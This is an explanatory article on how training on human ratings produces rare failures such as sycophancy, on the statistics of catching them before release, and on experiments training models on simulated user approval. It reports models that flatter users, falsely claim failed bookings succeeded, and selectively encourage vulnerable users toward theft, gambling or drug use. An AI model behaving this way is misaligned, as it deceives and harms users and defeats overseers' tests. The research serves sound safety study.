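# Detecting failures caused by training on human ratings that appear only in wide deployment

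## How training on human ratings creates failures, and how a release is checked

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on ratings of its answers. This training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common and poorly rated kinds less common. The rater may be a paid annotator, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, or another model standing in for either. Developers now also use other training material, such as examples written to fit a published set of principles, but human feedback is still central to the process, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

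The responses people rate highly are mostly the ones that help them. When they aren't, the model can acquire an optimisation artefact, an unwanted habit that took hold because it raised the score. The best-known example is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) concentrates on agreement with false beliefs, such as confirming a wrong sum or accepting a mistaken premise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds "social sycophancy", in which the model affirms the person. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they said.

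Some of these habits are too rare or too mild to show up in a test before release, but they still reach many people afterwards. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on 29 September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The count may include some people more than once, because one person can have several accounts or devices (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). If the figure is accurate, a behaviour that affects one user in 10,000 in a given week affects 120,000 people. A developer who first tested the model on 1,000 users would probably not see a single case.

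### Scoring answers and shifting the model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already trained on examples of good answers. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any answer. The usual fit assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

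P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of them choose A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1950s formula for turning pairwise choices into a ranking.

Reinforcement learning comes next. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is any score that has this effect, and a reward model fitted to raters' choices is only one source. OpenAI says it tries to score, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

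The developer also decides how much weight each signal gets. If the total is a simple weighted sum, a user-approval signal with a small weight does little more than break ties between accurate answers. Increasing that weight can make a pleasing wrong answer score higher than a correct one, even though the accuracy signal hasn't changed.

The model then writes new answers with its altered probabilities, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loop as the main difference from training on fixed examples, because the current version of the model writes each round of answers. A quirk that scores well therefore turns up more often in the next round, where it can earn more reward. To limit the drift, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those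 it started with.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In an invented example, a user writes, "I've worked out that I'll clear this loan in eight years," but the true figure is eleven. One answer corrects the figure. Another, equally fluent and warm, congratulates the user on the plan. Out of every 100 raters who compare the two, 55 choose the congratulation and 45 the correction. Hardly anyone reading the annotations would notice such a small preference.

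Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the lean becomes a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of the training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, which is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. If the model at first endorses the user's wrong figure in 20% of its answers, that share rises to 23% at β = 1, 41% at β = 5, 65% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 20, even though the raters' lean was only 55 to 45.

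Training of this kind keeps making the higher-scoring response more likely for as long as it continues, rather than reproducing the raters' split. Because the reward in the example depends on agreement and not on loans, the model also becomes more likely to agree with a user who is wrong about a medicine dose or a colleague's motives. Training would amplify raters' preference for warmth or a confident tone in the same way.

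The example simplifies real training by making the two answers equal in everything except agreement. Real raters also like correct answers, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong rejections of the agreeing answer can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Under light optimisation, training also increases agreement very little if the model almost never agreed with a given error to begin with, because the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × the score difference, where p is the initial share.

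Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a right answer, and produced 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Next, the researchers had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the top score, which imitates training pressure with less compute. As N grew, agreement with the error rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on those where correcting answers had. So the same optimisation can make a model more truthful on most prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority, and a developer who looks only at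 the average may record an improvement.

An artefact can also spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which ChatGPT models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, had scored answers with these creatures higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. The developers applied that reward only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that setting.

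A related effect is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define as the regime in which further increases in the proxy reward, the score used in training, lower the true reward that the score was supposed to track. The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could check the true reward at every stage. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. Aouad and colleagues found that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the rating data. Under that law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the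 attainable gain by about a quarter.

In these experiments the gold reward is defined as what the raters want, and the damage comes from a reward model that has learned this imperfectly. In the loan example, the reward model has learned exactly what the raters want, and the problem is the raters' own preference. More ratings of the same kind would reduce the error in the reward model but would not change that preference. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the lean towards agreement remains even with unlimited comparisons.

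### Why small tests miss these failures

The simplest reason a test misses a failure is that the failure is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The test can therefore miss a failure even if its queries are exactly like the live ones. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for exchanges that could distort what a user believes, values or does. Severe belief distortion, such as the model confirming a delusion or fabricating information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a thousand conversations would contain fewer than one case on average, while an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily.

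Other failures are common, but no single instance is bad enough to be marked as a failure. OpenAI says of its creature metaphors that one "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", but the metaphors appeared too often. Social sycophancy is similar, with higher stakes. Cheng and colleagues point out that questions about personal life have no answer key, so neither users nor developers can easily tell from one reply whether the support was deserved. The pattern became clear only when they compared rates and found that, across 11 models, the assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

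Harm can also build up over one person's interactions with a model. Sharma and colleagues argue that interactions can look harmless one at a time but compound when someone keeps acting on distorted beliefs. A test made of separate one-question prompts cannot detect this, however many prompts it has.

A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate among a few users. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A test set that mirrors overall traffic can miss such failures because much of it will be code, and one that a developer writes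 from scratch can miss them because it will reflect the developer's idea of a typical user.

A larger or better-aimed sample helps with all of that, but not if the judges who score the test share the raters' preference. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. People who discussed a real conflict of their own with the sycophantic model became 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than people who talked to the other model. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Participants who only read a stranger's dilemma and a reply to it, and judged from the stranger's point of view, also rated the sycophantic reply about 9% higher. So people with no stake in the conflict can have the same preference, and paid annotators may well have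 it too.

Checking that raters agree with one another does not reveal biases they share. Annotators who work under the same conditions can lean in the same direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) emphasises, and their agreement then looks like reliability. Replacing them with a grader, a model instructed to label the answers, may introduce further biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a response, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging several such judges reduces their random differences but not the biases they have in common. Confirming a high reward score with fresh human judgements, as is usually advised, exposes mistakes in the reward model, but the new judges may like flattery as much as the old ones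 did.

The strength of the shared preference is less certain. Users in the Claude study gave a thumbs-up to conversations with distorting potential more often than to conversations in general. The researchers also used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke such behaviour, and the share of bad answers neither rose nor fell much. The reward model therefore favoured the behaviour less than users' ratings did, but did not reliably discourage it.

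### The order of checks around a release

OpenAI described its review process in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had gone through that process. A release candidate often combines many small training changes that staff have tested separately, so the combination is new when the review begins.

Offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before users see it. OpenAI's prompt sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. These tests are easy to repeat and let developers compare a model exactly with the previous version, but they only measure behavior that someone thought to write a prompt for.

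Experts then spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice an odd tone that no dataset covers. But a handful of testers will have far fewer conversations than users do after release, and they are unlikely to resemble the users who encounter a failure most often.

Safety evaluations can block a launch. In the 2025 description, they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, OpenAI also tested for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. An assistant that agrees too readily with a well-meaning user falls largely outside these categories.

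If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares their behavior. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This is the first check that draws on ordinary users' own conversations, so it is the first with a fair chance of including the personal topics where problems are concentrated. But these metrics mostly measure approval, so if training has made the model more pleasing at users' expense, the change can look like a success.

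The next step is the rollout, which a developer can stage by giving the model to a growing share of users and checking it before each increase. Meanwhile, staff monitor early usage, user feedback and other signals from production traffic, which is the conversations that real users have with the released model. Only production traffic includes enough conversations for a behaviour that affects one user in 10,000 to appear many times, and by the time staff can see it there, those users have already received the answers.

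## How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

The number of answers a developer must test before release depends on whether the aim is to see a rare behaviour once, to show that it has become more common, or to rule out failures that nobody has described yet. The simplest calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, that the answers are independent of each other, and that the developer notices every failure. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the developer usually needs to test more answers than calculated.

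### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, the probability that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)^n. If it occurs once in 1,000 answers, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not showing the behaviour at all.

After a clean test, the developer wants to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Therefore

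p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 1,000 answers with no failures are consistent with any failure rate up to 3 in 1,000. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 answers with no failures, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes 3 million.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 test prompts are about relationships, finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% on that topic. The rule gives an upper bound, so treating it as the actual frequency can make an unobserved problem look more common than it is.

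*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that a count of zero means little unless one knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. The formula can account for this. If a grader catches only half of the failures, 1,000 answers with no detected failures count as only 500, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6 in 1,000.

### Telling whether a rate has risen

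An update usually replaces a model that already shows some of the behaviour, so the developer needs to compare two rates. The standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 independent answers per group.

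Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 answers takes about 235,000 answers per group because even a group that large contains only about 24 failures from the old model and 47 from the new one. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 8 (the square root of 24 + 47). The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times as large, which is just enough for the chosen error rates. A doubling from 1 to 2 per 100 would need only about 2,300 answers per group, while a rise of a tenth, from 1 to 1.1 per 10,000, would need more than 16 million.

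These figures count independent answers, and answers to the same user aren't independent. One person tends to return to the same subjects and phrase requests in the same way. Earlier turns also stay in the conversation, so a model that has endorsed a mistaken belief is likely to build on it in its next reply. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per user and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same user. With 20 answers per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the comparison needs about 680,000 answers per group instead of 235,000.

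In the extreme case, one user in 10,000 gets the bad behaviour in every answer and nobody else ever does. If everyone uses the assistant equally, one answer in 10,000 is still bad. But 235,000 answers at 20 per user come from only 11,750 people, of whom about 1.2 on average are affected. There is a 31% chance that the sample includes none of them and so contains no failures, whereas independent sampling would produce about 24 on average. Taking one answer from each user would remove this problem, but it would also hide any harm that builds up over a long exchange.

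### A threshold for failures nobody has described

Both calculations so far assume that the developer knows which behaviours to count. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered a prediction about behaviours not yet on their list, committing to it before they looked at the outcome data. They predicted in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT's use of GPT-5.4 Thinking at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". This is the lowest prevalence at which a type would almost certainly occur often enough for their audit to find it.

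They required at least 10 occurrences in the sample, allowed for at most 10 new types, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the smallest rate for which

P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

where N is the number of sampled answers, about 700,000. In a sample this large, the probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, N × θ. A type expected to occur 10 times will fall short of 10 in nearly half of all samples. With an expected count of 15 it falls short 7% of the time, and with 20 it falls short 0.5% of the time. So θ = 20/700,000, which is about 0.00286%, or one answer in 35,000.

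The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower for the same sample. The difference comes mostly from requiring 10 occurrences instead of one, which seems worthwhile because a single odd answer is easy to dismiss as an accident. The limit of 10 new types matters much less, since allowing 100 would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%.

The result depends much more on another assumption, that the audit finds every new type that occurs at least 10 times. If the audit has a 20% chance of overlooking a type even when the sample contains 10 examples, the risk of missing that type is at least 20% however many answers the researchers collect. They cite one earlier failure that the audit would have caught as evidence of its sensitivity, but they call this evidence limited because that failure was fairly common. The calculation also treats the sampled answers as independent,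 so it can be too optimistic about a failure confined to a few users. Even if these assumptions hold, much rarer failures are unlikely to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody reads 700,000 answers by hand, so a grader usually labels them. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 answer in 10,000, and a grader catches 90% of the cases while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless answers. These would be good results on an ordinary benchmark. On a million answers, they produce roughly the following counts:

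| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. Harmless answers outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. The share of answers flagged is also about eleven times the true share of bad answers. Passing the flagged answers to a second grader with the same error rates would leave 81 correct flags and one false one, if the two graders' mistakes were unrelated. If both graders make mistakes on the same misleading answers, the improvement is smaller.

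A developer can correct the prevalence without knowing which individual flags are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the problem in terms of sensitivity, the share of real cases a grader catches, and specificity, the share of harmless answers it correctly passes. People and the grader both label a calibration set, which gives estimates of the two quantities. The usual correction is then

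corrected prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

When the behaviour is rare, small errors can greatly distort the correction, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the grader really flags 0.11% of harmless answers but the developer believes it flags 0.10%, the corrected prevalence is 2.1 per 10,000, more than double the true value. An error in the other direction can make the estimate negative. People would have to label about 380,000 harmless answers to measure the false-flag rate to within 0.01 of a percentage point, which defeats much of the purpose of having a grader.

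Having people read all 1,090 flagged answers takes less work. It would confirm the 90 real cases and give a lower bound on the prevalence. It would not find the cases the grader missed, and random checks of unflagged answers reveal little about them. If people checked 10,000 unflagged answers and found no failures, then by the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, three times the true prevalence.

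Comparing models is harder still, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. If both models fail once in 10,000 answers but the new one's style raises the grader's false-flag rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, a correction calibrated on the old model will make the failure rate appear to double. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends measuring the grader's quality separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a strong warning against using one calibration for both. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can reverse which one appears better.

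### Estimating rates too low to observe

All of these methods depend on observing failures. Other methods get more information from each prompt, because a model that gives a harmless answer once may still have some chance of giving a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a test set, then use the prompts with the highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

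The prediction comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is in the test set. Extending the line predicts the highest scores among more prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Even if none of the first 1,000 prompts produced a failure, the fitted line would predict a probability of about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

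Their main test used model-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For these, the researchers varied the instructions given to the model and forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

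These forecasts assume that test prompts and later use come from the same distribution, and they rely on a line fitted to only ten points. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a real one can be a million times the size. Most of the chemical and biological tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token (the piece of text it produces at each step). Sycophancy can take many forms, so this method would miss most of them, and the alternative of sampling each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute.

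Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that expense with importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and then weight each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = average of [bad or not (1 or 0) × probability under original / probability under altered]

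Suppose the original model gives a sycophantic answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one does so once in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are sycophantic. If each of those was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, each counts as 0.001 of a case. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing a sycophantic one.

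The researchers make the altered model by steering. They compare the network's internal activity on examples with and without the unwanted trait, then add the average difference to that activity while the model writes. If they add too much, the model produces bad answers that the original would hardly ever write, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. To stay closer to the original, the researchers blend the two models' probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a subset of prompts.

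The tests of importance sampling covered 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, with 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. They also measured sycophancy and hallucination (fabricating information) in two of the models, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and its advantage grew as the behaviour became rarer. The reference is noisy at the lowest rates, since a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in 10,000 samples.

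The same work shows why an estimate for a single prompt shouldn't be trusted on its own. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% under the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. To predict the worst case over new prompts, the researchers estimated the risk for 30% of the reworded requests and compared the resulting forecast with the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the split was random, so versions of the same request presumably fell in both groups. Predicting the risk when new users ask about new subjects would be harder.

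Steering also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually lack. More importantly for sycophancy, the 20 questions were chosen to provoke it. The researchers say a typical harmless prompt has a negligible probability of producing a sycophantic answer, and they leave estimating its frequency in ordinary use to future work.

Importance sampling can also sample prompts instead of answers, which suits a model that nearly always behaves well but fails on a few unusual inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, using tokens for which the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random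 inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and reweights the results. The other, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that produces the token. Its best version splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Each part from one sample can then be combined with the other part from any sample, so 65,000 real samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by their ratio to the truth, so mistaking 1 in a million for 1 in a billion counted as a large error. Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation. A baseline that fitted a bell curve barely improved on a constant guess.

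Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the approach that did worse, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, even though such inputs may exist. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible. The probability of that output is still easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. Their experiments used inputs made of independently drawn tokens and outputs one token long, which are very different from a conversation with a user who wants reassurance.

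In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words. Very rare behaviours give these agents almost no reward to learn from. The lab therefore drew answers from a separate model and used them to compute the "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often and how strongly the tested model would show the behaviour. This gives the search a smoother reward, according to Schwettmann (2025) in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab for job-seekers, lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models among those tested and says the agents found models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In a follow-up, *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 1,300 behaviour patterns that automated methods had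 brought out.

The bound applies to the prompts the agent wrote, and even for those it can be far below the true rate. It also doesn't measure how often users write similar prompts, a gap that Schwettmann acknowledges. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence that none exists, because another search method may find one.

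Searching for kinds of prompt instead of individual prompts narrows that gap. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles" that routinely lead a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. In Anthropic's account of the method, one model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries for each, and a third scores the answers for violations. A filter lowers the score of queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the search favours surprising failures. A developer could then measure a category's share of real traffic and multiply it by the failure rate there. A category that makes up 0.1% of traffic and fails 10% of the time would add 1 failure per 10,000 answers.

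### What a larger sample cannot repair

All of these methods depend on a person or model recognising the failure. Transluce's agents start from a written description, and Angell and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic only if a grader scores it at least 50 out of 100 for that trait. Schwettmann observes that even people find it hard to agree on what sycophancy is. A grader told to look for endorsed factual errors will pass a reply that wrongly assures a user they treated their sister well, whether it checks 1,000 answers or 700,000. OpenAI tries to get around this by auditing for new types of failure, but the auditor still has to notice that ten answers share a fault.

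The damage is worse when the failure raises the measured score. In the loan example, 55% of raters preferred the congratulation to the correction. Suppose training raises the share of answers that endorse the user's mistake from 20% to 41%, and the developer asks similar raters to compare the old and new models on such prompts. The raters will prefer the new model in about 51% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is 3 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000, the margin is 0.3 points, and the developer can be confident that raters prefer the new model, even though it endorses users' mistakes about twice as often.

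## Laboratory experiments that train models on user approval

A developer who releases a model doesn't know which flaws its training has produced. In a laboratory, researchers can decide what users reward, train a model on that reward and check whether the usual tests detect the resulting flaws. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024), researchers trained a small model on the approval of simulated users and found that it could learn to harm a few of them while treating everyone else well.

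### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model replied to a batch of opening messages, and another model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The user was usually played by a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but in one setting the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because the smaller model's reactions were too unrealistic.

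The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations then counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest counted as unrated, since real users rarely press either button. An update called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, made answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely. KTO can learn from single answers labelled good or bad, the kind of data thumbs buttons produce, whereas standard RLHF needs two answers to the same prompt. The next round started with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings levelled off.

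Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 openings for 28 sub-environments, grouped into four settings:

| Setting | Sub-environments | Openings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | To encourage drug use, theft, gambling or violence |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | To hide that a booking had failed |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | To nudge hesitant users towards a harmful choice |
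| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | To endorse the user's views, however extreme |

In the first runs, every user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. The therapy users wanted support for something they knew was bad for them. In one example, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit wants to take medication from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to manage the inventory so that nobody notices.

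In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, keep asking for details as if no error had occurred, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

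The simulated users who asked for advice had not decided whether to act. One, for example, wondered whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users took the harmful action much more often. On politics, the model already agreed with users a great deal before training, and training increased this further.

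These habits appeared within a few rounds. That surprised the researchers because the best-rated answers often contradicted the model's safety training, and the method could find them only by sampling answers at random and reinforcing the ones users liked.

### When only 2% of users reward the behaviour

Most people who tell a chatbot about their drinking probably wouldn't reward it for recommending another drink. The researchers therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The opening of each conversation included notes on the user's age, job, history and character, like those an assistant with a memory feature might keep. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the researchers instructed the model playing them to like encouragement. The notes on the other users described independent people, who rated such encouragement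 poorly.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

To see why training leads to this result, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 8 out of 10 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7.

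| What the model does | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 3 | 7 | 6.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8 | 7 | 7.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average rating, so training reinforces it, even though it scores only a tenth of a point higher than giving everyone sound advice. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2, a developer would need about 6,300 ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and would then record it as a small improvement.

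Measuring average harm would reveal almost as little. If the model gives gameable users harmful advice every time they ask for help, and never harms anyone else, 2% of therapy conversations are harmful. If therapy conversations make up 1% of all traffic, the overall rate is 1 in 5,000, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

A larger test helps only if its prompts include whatever triggers the behaviour. Researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users whether to try methamphetamine. The model advised strongly against it when it had no notes on the user, but recommended the drug when given notes describing a user who depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth. A test made of questions without such notes would therefore miss this failure, however many questions it contained.

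The trigger need not be related to vulnerability. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. In one run, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned this distinction faster than it had learned the original distinction. In another run, there were no notes, and the users' messages gave only faint hints. The model had difficulty telling the groups apart from one message but could do so easily from two turns of conversation. An auditor who tested only users described as gullible would have missed the model that responded to users whose favourite colour was red.

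The model targeted gameable users less precisely when conversations with both groups opened identically and it could tell users apart only by how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, and the invented ratings suggest how. Encouragement gains five points with a gameable user and loses five with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a slight hint that a user is one of them is enough, but if only 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The model should therefore make fewer mistakes with other users, who are the most likely to object, when gameable users are rarer.

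### Tests and filters that missed the harm

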